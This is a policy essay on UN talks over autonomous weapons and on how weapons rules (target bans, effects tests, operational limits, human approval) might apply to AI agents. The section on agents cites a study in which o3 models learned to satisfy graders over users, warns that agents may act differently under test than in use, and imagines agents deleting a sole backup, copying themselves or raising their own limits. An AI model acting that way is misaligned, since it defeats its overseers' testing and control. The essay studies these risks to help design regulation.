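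The lawyer's assessment of the people hunter will usually be unfavourable, because a thermal camera detects body heat but cannot distinguish a rifleman from a farmer or a medic. A determined government could still describe a lawful attack, perhaps against a trench that civilians left months ago. The ICRC would reply that soldiers in the trench may surrender during those two hours. Under the effects test, the two sides would argue about each attack separately, usually after it happened, whereas the target line settles the question when an engineer loads the profile.

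The target line is clear, but it bans some attacks that might have been lawful and doesn't cover the radar-hunting weapon that crashes into a civilian airport. The ICRC therefore proposes it in addition to the effects line. In the expert group, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots also asked for both a ban on autonomous weapons that nobody can use under proper control and a ban on those that target people.

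China's list of five characteristics would ban neither munition. Both are lethal and arguably autonomous once they are searching, but both can be aborted, which is enough to exempt them. They also don't evolve. Even a harsh critic who considered the people hunter indiscriminate could find only three of the five characteristics in it.

### How a list of properties can ban nothing

Under China's criteria, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five listed characteristics, so each added characteristic can only narrow the ban. The ban cannot cover more weapons than have the rarest characteristic, and if any one characteristic is found in no weapon, the ban covers nothing.

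If China's proposal bans only weapons that have every characteristic on its list, it may well cover no weapons. One characteristic is that the weapon cannot be stopped, and no commander wants such a weapon, since it might attack the army that launched it. A manufacturer that did design one could escape the ban by adding a radio receiver for a stop command. The fourth characteristic is that the weapon kills indiscriminately. Such weapons are already unlawful, so the proposal would add no new prohibition.

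China's paper presents the five characteristics together as the basic characteristics of one kind of weapon, though it doesn't say outright that a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable. Reading it to mean that any one is enough would be absurd, because every rifle is lethal. Some weapons would also fit neither class. A weapon that kills everyone it encounters but can be switched off lacks one of the unacceptable characteristics, yet it can't be acceptable either, because it breaks humanitarian law.

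A drafter could repair the list by using the first two characteristics to define which weapons are in question, then banning any of those weapons that has at least one of the other three. In the notation above, the banned class becomes L ∩ A ∩ (T ∪ I ∪ E). This would cover a weapon that nobody can stop, even if it is accurate, and a weapon that rewrites its own targeting in flight, even if it has an off-switch. China has not proposed this, and any army that hopes to field weapons that learn would resist it. The eleven-state draft protocol of 2022 had a smaller version of the list's problem, because it joined two conditions with "and". In negotiations over a list, "and" is the easiest concession to offer, because it narrows the ban without making the list look shorter.

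### Whether existing law is enough

The United States and Russia doubt that states need new bans. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States argued that humanitarian law already contains the necessary prohibitions and that states should clarify how they apply. It noted that militaries had for decades used weapons that select and engage targets, such as the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems, without legal controversy. It accepts two tiers, but would limit the first to weapons that are unlawful by their nature.

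The United States also made a humanitarian argument, warning in its submission that new bans could hold back "smart" weapons and leave armies with "dumb" ones that endanger more civilians. A machine can hit an incoming missile faster and more accurately than a human gunner. It can also carry out a person's intention better than the person does. For example, a US Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and returns control once the danger has passed.

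Russia took a similar position in September 2026, days after joining the consensus on the elements. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions and said that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm, according to a transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia considers human control important but wants each state to decide what form it takes.

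At the same meeting, Austria answered that states need legal clarity, because a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law that everyone says is sufficient. Turkey had just illustrated the problem by explaining that the same "must" would bind different states differently. A ban that repeats the law can still help if it settles one interpretation, so the objection that it "only restates" the law is weaker than it sounds. But the elements settle few interpretations, and Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

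The ICRC goes further and wants rules beyond existing law. Humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, so unlike a ban on development, it does not cover a police force that buys the people hunter to patrol a border in peacetime.

The American argument about accuracy is strong for some weapons and weak for others. Its main examples are systems that defend ships and bases against missiles, which no serious proposal would ban. The ICRC's ban would not cover the radar hunter either. To make a humanitarian case against that ban, opponents would have to show that a machine hunting people spares more civilians than a soldier doing the same job, and the American examples are not evidence of that. The argument would be convincing against a ban on all autonomous weapons, but hardly anyone in the talks still asks for one.

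Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had judged the agreed text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, but the conference ended without a mandate to do so. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to American and Russian opposition.

### Who would have to foresee what an agent does

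The effects test looks like the easiest of the three lines to apply to general AI agents. It does not mention targets or explosives, and it fits the basic worry about agents, that they might do things nobody could foresee or stop. But it depends on a person to anticipate the effects. In an attack, that is usually a commander who knows the weapon, the area and the purpose. Even there, Boulanin and colleagues found it unclear whether one person must foresee everything or several people can each contribute a part, and how long before the attack they may assess the effects.

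With agents, the knowledge needed to anticipate harm is more scattered. Suppose a company tells an agent to cut its computing bill by a fifth, and the agent deletes a server that holds the only backup of the company's customer records. None of the three parties involved had all the information needed to anticipate the loss. The model's developer knew how the model tended to behave but did not know the server existed. The firm that assembled the agent knew that it could delete servers but not what the company would ask it to do. The company knew the instruction, and perhaps the server, but not how the agent would interpret "cut".

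A workable rule would have to divide the task in the same way. The developer could be responsible for the model's general tendencies, the assembler for what the agent's tools allow it to do, and the customer for what is at stake in its own systems. Someone would also have to be responsible for the combination, or each party would blame the other two. The assembler is the natural choice because it decides which tools the model gets.

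What people are expected to predict also has to change. Nobody can list in advance the steps that an open-ended task will involve, which is much of the reason to use an agent. Weapons law does not require that much. One delegation reminded the expert group that the legal standard is "prospective and not of perfect prediction" (United Nations), and another said a weapon need only be "sufficiently or adequately" predictable to inform human judgement (United Nations). Commanders need not know which of three radars a munition will hit, provided that all three are lawful targets. The equivalent for agents would be to predict the kinds of effect an agent could have and the worst plausible outcome, but not the steps it will take.

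People must be much more confident that a system won't cause unforeseen harm when it is used at large scale. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions to finish a task, and each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious, unforeseen harm. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one such harm is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2 per cent. A commander might accept that risk for one munition, but a company running a million such tasks would cause about 20,000 serious harms every day if it ran them daily.

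Testing can establish that failure rates are low, but only with very many trials. If testers run n representative tasks and see no failures, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that fewer than one task in a million goes badly wrong, they need about three million tasks without a failure. Automated testing might manage this for short tasks, but it would be very expensive for jobs that take an agent all day. The formula also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in testing as it will in use.

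### Why an agent may behave differently in use

An agent that is careful on its own may be less careful in a group. Suppose a developer tests one agent and finds that it checks its work, and a customer then runs it alongside twenty others. If each agent proceeds as though another has already checked, an error can pass through all of them. Anticipating what the agents will do therefore has to cover the whole team, and whoever assembles the team would have to test them together.

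Training can also make test results misleading. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model may learn to do the task or to do whatever the grader rewards, and in training the two usually look the same. To tell them apart, researchers from the testing organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it did. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward.

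A model that has learned to produce what graders reward may also do well on a regulator's test, because that test is graded too. Three million flawless trials would then be weak evidence of how the model will behave once it is deployed without supervision. The radar-hunting weapon doesn't have a closely similar problem, because its sensor works the same way on a test range as in a war.

A rule based only on whether anyone can anticipate the effects would be weak, so the test has to depend mainly on whether anyone can limit them.

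### The missing standard

The test in paragraph 32 is whether people can limit a weapon's effects "as required by IHL". IHL requires distinction, proportionality and precaution, and these duties determine which effects are unacceptable. Lawyers disagree about hard cases, but they start from the same rules, which cover any weapon in any war.

AI has no equally general standard. A rule that nobody may run an agent whose effects they cannot limit "as required by law" would leave unclear which law applies. An agent that moves money comes under financial rules, one that reads medical files under privacy rules, and one that breaks into a network under criminal law, and these laws differ between countries. Much of what people fear from general agents, such as thousands of them crowding out human users of a public service, may break no law anywhere.

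The drafter could fill the gap with a short list of effects serious enough to ban in any country. Large-scale loss of life and the disabling of power or water supplies belong on it, and published AI red lines already include candidates. Governments might agree on a short list, but it would leave out whatever its drafters failed to imagine. Humanitarian law avoids this problem by using general principles, which took governments more than a century to work out.

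A ban by target would avoid some of the difficulty. Drafters could forbid general agents from operating certain systems, such as the controls of a nuclear power station, just as the ICRC would forbid autonomous weapons from engaging people. An inspector could check compliance without predicting anything. The ban would not help if an agent caused a blackout indirectly, by deleting files that the station's engineers rely on.

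### All agents, none or some

The effects test could ban every general agent or none, depending on how strictly the drafter reads it. If people must foresee every significant effect, even the holiday planner fails, because nobody knows in advance which of its bookings will go wrong. If they need only a general expectation that the agent will be helpful and a button that stops it, every developer can pass by writing a paragraph and adding the button.

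The drafter can define a narrower class by asking whether someone can state an agent's worst effect and enforce that limit from outside the agent. The holiday planner passes this test if it pays with a card that the bank has capped at €1,000. It may choose a terrible hotel, but nobody has to predict its steps to know that it cannot spend more than €1,000. Agents that work on copies of files, inside a closed network, or with permissions that expire after an hour can pass in the same way.

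Some agents could not pass on any honest assessment:

- an agent that can copy itself to computers its operator does not control;
- an agent that can grant itself new permissions or raise its own spending cap;
- an agent that keeps retraining itself while in use, so that nobody has tested the current version;
- an agent that its operator has no reliable means of stopping.

The last two criteria resemble China's "evolution" and "impossibility of termination". Joined by "or", they give the effects test content that it lacks on its own. Unlike the cumulative list, they describe software that people could build and might well want for commercial reasons, such as an agent that improves itself overnight.

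So the test can ban a definable class, but applying it to agents raises complications that munitions do not. Even if each agent is limited, a group of them can have a much larger effect. A thousand agents with €1,000 each can spend a million euros, and if they share a model, they may all make the same mistake in the same minute. The assembler would therefore have to state the worst effect the whole fleet could have.

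The banned class also grows as agents become more capable. A closed network contains an agent only if the agent cannot break out, and a model that is very good at finding software flaws might find one in the network. The same arrangement could therefore be legal for this year's model and illegal for next year's under the same rule. This is appropriate, but it means someone has to keep checking whether the network is secure enough to hold the agent, and the agent's own test results may be an unreliable measure of the danger.

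Paragraph 32 does not assign the burden of proof. If a regulator must prove that nobody can limit an agent's effects, the ban will rarely apply, because the developer holds most of the evidence. If the developer must prove that its limits on the agent work, the ban may cover many of the strongest agents until testing improves. The American objection to weapons bans is stronger here, because a strict burden could keep useful agents out of hospitals and laboratories where a careful one would do more good than harm. A drafter might put the burden on the developer only for agents with access to something dangerous, and on the regulator for the rest, such as agents that plan holidays.

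The hardest case is a model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. Each user can still limit an agent's spending or network access, so each agent might be allowed when judged separately. But the developer can no longer limit what any of the agents do, or withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. If the duty to limit effects falls only on whoever runs an agent, publishing the weights is legal however capable the model is. If the duty also falls on the developer, publishing the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model is prohibited, and the ban has to apply before anyone downloads them.

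## Setting conditions for systems that stay legal

Most autonomous weapons would fall outside every ban that states have seriously discussed, so the regulated tier sets the rules for how armies may use them. The GGE on LAWS rolling text of December 2025 sets out detailed conditions. Paragraph 6 of Box III requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" for lawful use. Paragraph 7 lists measures for achieving this, paragraph 8 extends the rules to design and development, and Box IV covers preparation such as testing and training.

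Pakistan explained the difference between judgement and control to the expert group in September 2025, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21). Judgement means answering legal questions, such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Control means being able to act on the answers by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target. An officer may have only one of the two, for example when they can watch a video feed but cannot abort the attack, or when they have an abort button but no picture of the target and so little basis for judging whether to press it.

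The word "conditions" slightly overstates the force of these measures. Paragraph 7 and Box IV both use "should", and under Box IV states are to take the steps "in addition to their legal obligations", which implies that the steps are not obligations. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots asked the expert group to delete that phrase because it wanted the whole text to become binding law (*Box IV*, 2026). At the review conference in November, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but left its legal status unsettled, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

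### The measures in the December 2025 text

Under the first condition in paragraph 7, states should operate autonomous weapons under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives "due regard" to ethical considerations. Ethics might matter when an attack is lawful but a commander would still hold back, for instance from bombing conscripts who pose no immediate danger.

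Under the next measure, those responsible should restrict an operation's types of target, duration and area, and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake by itself, so that they can anticipate and control its effects. The expert group's 2023 report had already called for limits on targets, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. A separate measure would confine weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

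The weapon also must not "significantly" modify its mission parameters (the target criteria and operating area that people entered beforehand) without human intervention, including by learning in flight. A later draft used "substantially", and on 3 September 2026 the chair changed to "material" because the older word was ambiguous (United Nations transcript). None of the three words makes clear whether a munition may extend its search by 500 metres to follow a moving tank.

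Finally, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or neutralise itself. Under the "and/or" wording, a munition that cannot receive an abort command, for example because an enemy has jammed its radio link, could still comply if a timer disables it after an hour, although nobody could stop it before then.

Box IV deals mainly with what happens before an attack. Besides legal reviews, it asks states to:

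- review later modifications that affect how a weapon finds or attacks targets;
- test weapons, including in realistic simulations of their use;
- train commanders and operators in what the weapons can and cannot do;
- reduce unintended bias, including in data sets;
- reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement.

A government can demonstrate a perimeter or a timer to an inspector, but it would find it much harder to show that its operators do not trust the machine too much. Box IV gives no method for showing this.

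### Why limits on place and time work

Limits on an operation can make an imperfect weapon safer without improving its software. Suppose, with invented figures, that a weapon searches 100 square kilometres for army lorries. Each square kilometre contains 5 civilian lorries that look similar, and the weapon mistakes 1 per cent of these lookalikes for targets. The expected number of wrongful matches is the area times the density times the error rate:

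100 × 5 × 0.01 = 5

If the commander confines the search to 4 square kilometres, the result is:

4 × 5 × 0.01 = 0.2

The weapon is no better at recognising lorries, but it now encounters 20 civilian ones instead of 500. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match falls from more than 99 per cent to about 18 per cent.

A longer search raises the risk of a wrongful match because new lorries keep arriving. If 2 more lookalikes enter each square kilometre every hour, the weapon will have encountered 60 of them in the small area after five hours, and the expected number of wrongful matches rises to 0.6. A long search also leaves the commander relying on old information about who is in the area.

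The choice of target can matter even more than the area searched. If the weapon targets radars, and there is only one civilian lookalike for every 10 square kilometres, searching 100 square kilometres gives an expected 0.1 wrongful matches. This supports the ICRC's request to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A civilian bus, by contrast, can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may have returned to its normal route by the time the weapon strikes.

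All these calculations depend on an error rate measured in advance. 한겨레21 gives the example of a system that is trained to attack snow-covered military lorries and then attacks a civilian lorry under a white sheet. If unexpected conditions raised the error rate from 1 to 50 per cent, even the search of 4 square kilometres would produce 10 wrongful matches on average. A limit of two engagements would still keep wrongful strikes to two at most, so it is the most useful limit when the testers' estimate is badly wrong. A munition with one warhead has such a limit built in, but an armed drone or an automatic gun does not.

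Commanders can also defeat the purpose of an area limit by splitting a search among several weapons. Twenty-five weapons, each confined to 4 square kilometres, can together search 100 square kilometres, and the expected number of wrongful matches is again 5. The December text partly addresses this by referring to "the scale of the operation" as well as to the individual weapon.

### What a commander cannot verify at launch

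However small the area, the commander still does not know which object the weapon will attack. Additional Protocol I obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides this duty into four tasks:

1. gathering information about the possible target;
2. assessing how reliable that information is;
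3. deciding whether such a target is lawful;
4. confirming that the particular object about to be hit is the one assessed.

In a post for the Lieber Institute, Sari applies this to the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that hunts radars. Its users may launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. It circles, compares the signals it detects with a stored library and dives on a match, but aborts if the radar stops transmitting. People have already decided that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, filled the library and set how close a match must be, while the weapon gathers the information, assesses the match and picks out the radar. The commander cannot complete the duty to verify the target at launch, because no particular radar has been identified yet. For the same reason, no one can fully weigh the civilian harm around a target whose location is unknown.

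The ICRC, by contrast, holds that the attack begins when someone switches the weapon on, and that this person must already be confident that any strike it might make would be legal. The ICRC's proposed limits on targets, area and duration are meant to make such confidence realistic. In the Lieber Institute post that describes this view, Sari objects that the ICRC also expects attackers to keep gathering information during an attack, as far as feasible. A weapon that selects its own target has to do at least some of that itself.

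Sari has the better argument on verification. Tight limits can reduce the number of unverified lorries from 500 to 20, but some will remain unverified as long as the weapon selects its own targets. The ICRC's rule is still a sensible precaution, because a commander who cannot vouch for those 20 lorries can decide not to launch.

Sari sees three ways to complete the checks after launch. The weapon could return control to a person before it strikes, but this slows it down and removes much of the reason for using it. It could make the legal assessments itself, but few people believe current systems can weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Or it could break off any attack that raises a legal question it cannot assess. This last option is the least technically demanding, but the weapon would often return without striking, because it would have to break off even if the attack was expected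 to damage only an empty civilian building.

The argument also affects how to read the measure on the chain of command. "Assessment of legal obligations by a human" could mean that a person must make every legal assessment, or only that a person must answer for how the assessments are made. Sari defends the second reading because the first would make every weapon in the regulated tier unlawful. But if a machine carries out part of the duty, people need to know how well it does so. The June 2026 rolling text required a weapon's main functions to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which Sari considered a threshold for delegating a task to the machine. Ten days after Sari's post appeared, the expert group adopted a report without that requirement.

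### What the final report dropped

UNODA lists a rolling text of 5 June 2026, a draft report of 7 July, a revision of 3 September and the final report. The ICRC described the July draft before the last session. So did Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement from the session's second day. For the final report, 한겨레21 compared the published version with the June text. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), an Indian news agency's article, summarises the Washington Post's reporting on the changes that American and Russian diplomats obtained on the last day. Together these accounts give the following comparison:

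| Measure | December 2025 | July 2026 draft | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "human judgement and control" | Same order | "control and human judgment" |
| Assessment by a human | Legal obligations, with regard for ethics | Legal obligations and ethics | Ethics gone; human review of targets reportedly gone |
| Limits on the operation | Target types, duration, area, number of engagements | Same four | Number of engagements gone |
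| Military objects only | Included | Gone | Not reported as restored |
| Changes to the mission | No significant change without a human | Only a human may change targets and mission | Reportedly gone |
| Deactivation | Timely, and/or self-destruction or similar | Ability to deactivate or neutralise | No deletion reported |
| Review of modifications | Included | Included in the June text | Gone |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Absent | Included | Gone |
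| Design and development | Included | Included | References gone |

한겨레21 also found that the published report no longer contains the banned tier's prohibition on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited. This deletion would explain why the paragraph on legal reviews moved up by one number overnight, and it suggests that the "paragraph 32" Turkey cited on the last day was a different provision. The United States had called the prohibition redundant because another paragraph already required lawful use. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable assessment of expected harm, not foresight of a weapon's effects. The effects test may still be a good model for AI agents, but a drafter cannot present it as agreed by all CCW states in 2026.

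The sources conflict over whether the text still has a clause on changes to the mission. 한겨레21 reports that the clause is gone, but in the United Nations transcript of the last afternoon, Turkey still refers to a paragraph 36(d) on mission parameters. Delegates met again that evening, so they may have cut the clause then or replaced it with a milder one.

The negotiators probably removed a general duty of human assessment, which is a real loss but a smaller one than news reports about "human review" suggest. According to IANS, the deleted provision would have required people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. But the December text required a human to assess legal obligations, and Human Rights Watch described the July version in similar terms. Neither version, as described, required a person to approve each target. Such a rule would fit badly with the definition, which exempts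 a weapon when personnel determine its specific target.

The requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability were added after the December text. Russia, India and Israel complained that some of the terms were unclear. The University of Nottingham's representative then offered definitions, according to 한겨레21. Traceability, for example, meant recording and preserving a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that people could reconstruct them. Turkey objected that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it. Pakistan's reply is convincing. The case for deleting traceability was especially weak, because a weapon can keep a log even if nobody can predict everything it will do.

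Changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement" caused a serious dispute, because "human" naturally covers both nouns in the first phrase but only "judgement" in the second. Portugal and Pakistan were among those who wanted to keep the earlier order. Human Rights Watch had asked for "human" to be linked to both words. With the new order, a government could argue that a weapon's own software provides the control, as long as a person exercised judgement at some point.

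Some conditions remain. When presenting the report, the chair described a requirement for control and human judgement, and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life (United Nations). But the chair had weakened the wording on 3 September. Under the December text, people were to understand a weapon's effects, whereas states now need only ensure that the effects "can be understood". Turkey does not read the text as requiring constant direct control. Now that the limit on engagements is gone, the limits on operations are close to those in the 2023 report.

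### The same conditions for AI agents

The December measures transfer to agents fairly well, because most of them restrict the setting in which a system acts. An invented example is an agent that pays the suppliers of a medical clinic:

| Weapon measure | Counterpart for agents | The clinic's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | Permitted tools and actions | It can pay invoices but cannot open patient records |
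| Area | Accounts and systems within reach | It can use one bank account |
| Duration | Running time | Its access expires at 6 p.m. |
| Number of engagements | Number of actions and total spending | It can make 50 payments, up to €20,000 in all |
| No change of mission | No power to alter its own limits | It cannot add a supplier |
| Human judgement | Approval points | A person checks any change to a supplier's bank details |
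| Deactivation | Shutdown | One command stops the agent and its queued payments |

Limiting running time restricts an agent less than it restricts a weapon. A munition flies at a roughly known speed, but an agent might make ten payments in an hour or ten thousand, and its operator can run many copies at once. A time limit still helps prevent an agent from acting on an old price list or using a former employee's password. The drafter should also cap the number of actions and the amount spent to limit the total damage.

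The effect of a cap on actions follows from the same arithmetic as before. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent takes 20,000 actions and makes a serious error in 1 of every 10,000. The expected number of serious errors is:

20,000 × 1/10,000 = 2

With a cap of 500 actions, it is:

500 × 1/10,000 = 0.05

If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a run falls from about 86 per cent to about 5 per cent. But if the work needs 20,000 actions, the operator will start the agent 40 times, and the expected number of errors will again be 2 (40 × 0.05). The cap reduces the total number of errors only if it leads the operator to give the agent less work, or if somebody checks the results before starting the next run.

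The law also has to define what counts as one action. An agent can write a short program that deletes 3,000 files and run it with a single command. If the law counts commands, this is one action. Counting effects, such as files deleted or messages sent, would close this loophole, but the software around the agent would have to track them.

Serious errors may also be correlated. Suppose the agent works perfectly in 99 runs out of 100, but in the other run it mistakes the clinic's live records for a test copy, and 1 in 100 of its actions does serious damage. The average is still 1 serious error in 10,000 actions, but a bad run of 20,000 actions would cause about 200 serious errors, while a bad run of 500 would cause about 5. The cap still helps, but the average of 0.05 doesn't show that errors come in clusters. If all 40 runs use the same mistaken instructions, starting a new run does not remove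 the mistake.

A cap on actions gives little protection when a single action can do irreversible harm. An agent limited to 500 actions could publish the clinic's patient list with its first. The drafter therefore needs a separate rule for irreversible actions, which might withhold the permission they require or make them subject to a person's approval.

The rule against changing the mission needs some adjustment, because agents constantly revise their plans and would be of little use if they couldn't. The drafter should let an agent change its plan but not its limits. The clinic's agent, for example, may decide which invoice to pay first, but it may not raise its own spending cap to finish the job. Turkey took a similar view of weapons, saying the paragraph on mission parameters did not rule out autonomous functions within parameters a human had authorised.

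Shutting down an agent safely takes more than stopping it. An agent stopped halfway through moving a patient's file could leave the file in neither database. Payments it has scheduled for the next day, or work it has given to other agents, could also continue. A useful rule would require the system to cancel pending actions, stop any agents working for it and leave the records in a usable state. The rule could also require the agent's access to expire unless a person renews it. This expiry, the software equivalent of the munition's timer, would work even if the shutdown command never arrived.

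Someone has to build these controls before a customer can use them. A clinic cannot cap an agent's spending if the product has no such setting and the bank does not offer one. The loss of "design and development" from the weapons text would therefore be a bad precedent for agents. If the rules bind only users, a company could legally sell an agent that lacks the controls its customers need to follow those rules.

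### How much a human approver can add

Delay is one reason human approval suits AI agents better than weapons. Sari rejected returning control to a person during an attack because the delay defeats the purpose of the weapon. An agent paying invoices can usually wait until the next morning for approval, but the person approving the payments may not notice anything wrong.

Speed makes human review difficult. US forces used an Anthropic chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to IANS's summary of a Washington Post report. One team checking them one after another without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each. Several teams may have shared the work, and the figure alone does not show how carefully anyone checked. But when a machine produces suggestions faster, an organisation must either add reviewers or give each suggestion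 less time.

Nobody could approve every step of the agent that takes 20,000 actions, because at ten seconds each, the job would need more than 55 hours of uninterrupted attention. If the law required approval only for actions that are hard to undo, and these made up 1 per cent of the total, a reviewer would have 200 to check. At two minutes each, that would take almost seven hours, which is long but possible. Nobody would check the other 19,800, so the classification of actions has to be right.

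Automation bias becomes more likely when errors are rare. A reviewer who finds one bad action in 10,000 has seen 9,999 good ones and has every reason to expect another. The law should therefore care about how many errors the reviewer catches. If an agent is expected to make 2 serious errors and a person reviews every action, the expected number that remains is:

2 × (1 − the share of errors the reviewer catches)

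Out of every two errors, a reviewer who catches 90 per cent misses 0.2 on average, while one who catches 20 per cent misses 1.6. Both could use the same approval button, and both would satisfy a rule that only requires human approval.

Regulators could require companies to measure the difference by planting harmless errors among the real requests. The clinic's software might occasionally show the reviewer a fake invoice and block the payment if the reviewer approves it. A reviewer who stops 40 out of 50 fake invoices has a measured catch rate of 80 per cent. Reviewers would also have more reason to pay attention, since errors would be less rare. However, people may learn to recognise the fakes, and someone good at spotting a false invoice may be poor at spotting a flaw in a computer program.

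The law could also limit how many approvals one person handles in an hour, and the agent would have to wait once that limit was reached. This would resemble the limit on engagements that the expert group dropped, except that it would protect the reviewer's attention. Companies in a hurry would dislike being slowed down, much as armies would.

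## Choosing a forum and a decision rule

The conditions removed from the weapons text in September 2026 had wide support. They were removed because the expert group works by consensus, so the few states that disliked them could have blocked the whole report. The choice of forum therefore determines how much the least willing government can remove from a text.

Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons have worked mainly in the UN General Assembly, whose majority votes bind no one, and in the CCW, which could produce a binding protocol if no party objects.

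### Four votes in the General Assembly

The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on each draft resolution in the autumn. All 193 member states sit on the committee, and they vote again in the plenary, usually in December.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | Who voted no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241, plenary, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
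| 79/62, plenary, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 80/57, plenary, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 draft, First Committee, 29 October | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The 2023 figures come from the UN General Assembly's roll call for *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023). The 2024 and 2025 figures come from two United Nations publications, *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* and *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The 2026 committee vote comes from Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Committee and plenary totals usually differ a little. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the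 UN General Assembly* (2024) gives the 2024 committee vote as 161 to 3, and the plenary vote that year had five more in favour.

The majority has stayed about the same size since 2024, but the opposition has changed. The United States voted for the first resolution and against the last two. Israel went from abstaining to voting no. India voted against the first resolution but has not voted against one since. China abstained in 2023 and 2025.

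The two-tier approach entered these texts slowly. Resolution 78/241 does not mention it and mainly asks the Secretary-General to collect governments' views in a report. A year later, the Assembly noted the Secretary-General's calls for a binding instrument "in line with a two-tier approach" in the preamble to resolution 79/62, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). The preamble to resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), has a similar phrase. Both times the Assembly was only noting someone else's opinion. It did not ask for two tiers in the operative paragraphs, which contain its requests. Its requests did become firmer. In 2025 it asked CCW states to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations", and the 2026 draft calls on them to "advance to negotiations".

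With 166 votes, the majority could have opened treaty negotiations in New York in 2024. According to Human Rights Watch's *killer robots un vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), it did not because a small number of states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed the idea. The Assembly settled for two days of informal consultations in 2025. Minor (2024), in *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons*, attributes their length to a concerted push by states that opposed holding discussions outside the CCW. The expert group, by comparison, had 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026. Resolution 80/57 scheduled no further consultations in New York. Majority voting made little difference here because the majority was unwilling to proceed without the states it could outvote.

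### The last day of the September session

On 4 September 2026, before the report was ready, the chair, in den Bosch, called a formal sitting to record the group's understanding of its definition. There, Turkey's delegate read out a statement planned for after the adoption. Turkey would join the consensus, but it did not accept that the "must" paragraphs reflected customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. It also said that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument, and that nothing in the report required anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data.

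In den Bosch then suspended the meeting, proposed to "stop the clock" and asked delegates to come back at 7.30 p.m., according to the United Nations transcript. Stopping the clock is an old diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting continue after its time has run out.

IANS, summarising the Washington Post, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours that day bargaining over revisions, with the UN cameras off and campaigners out of the room. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many other delegations. A small foreign ministry would struggle to judge so many late changes overnight, even if it had the right to reject every one.

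The next day the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had reached consensus, as The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The CCW has 128 parties, and under a consensus rule silence counts as agreement, so the figure is weak evidence of how many governments liked the text. Within about a week, Panama regretted "very important gaps" and Switzerland regretted the loss of elements it considered central, according to the United Nations transcript.

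They accepted the report anyway because the group's mandate was ending. If the talks had failed, states that wanted rules would have gone to the review conference without an agreed text. States content with existing law had much less to lose, so the deadline mainly pressured those that wanted rules.

The number of parties also matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the 128 has a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a clause, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is:

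0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28

If each state had a 99% chance of accepting a clause, the clause would then fail almost three times out of four. In practice, governments coordinate and often prefer not to object alone, so their objections are not independent and the clause has better odds. Even so, a clause with overwhelming support can still fail.

### What governments wanted next

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that the expert group should remain "a forum for discussions" and that taking the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. The United States asked for a multi-year mandate with more sessions each year, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. It said the group had run out of time on some questions, such as when to review modified weapons. India also wanted more time to deliberate, and warned against stigmatising new technology.

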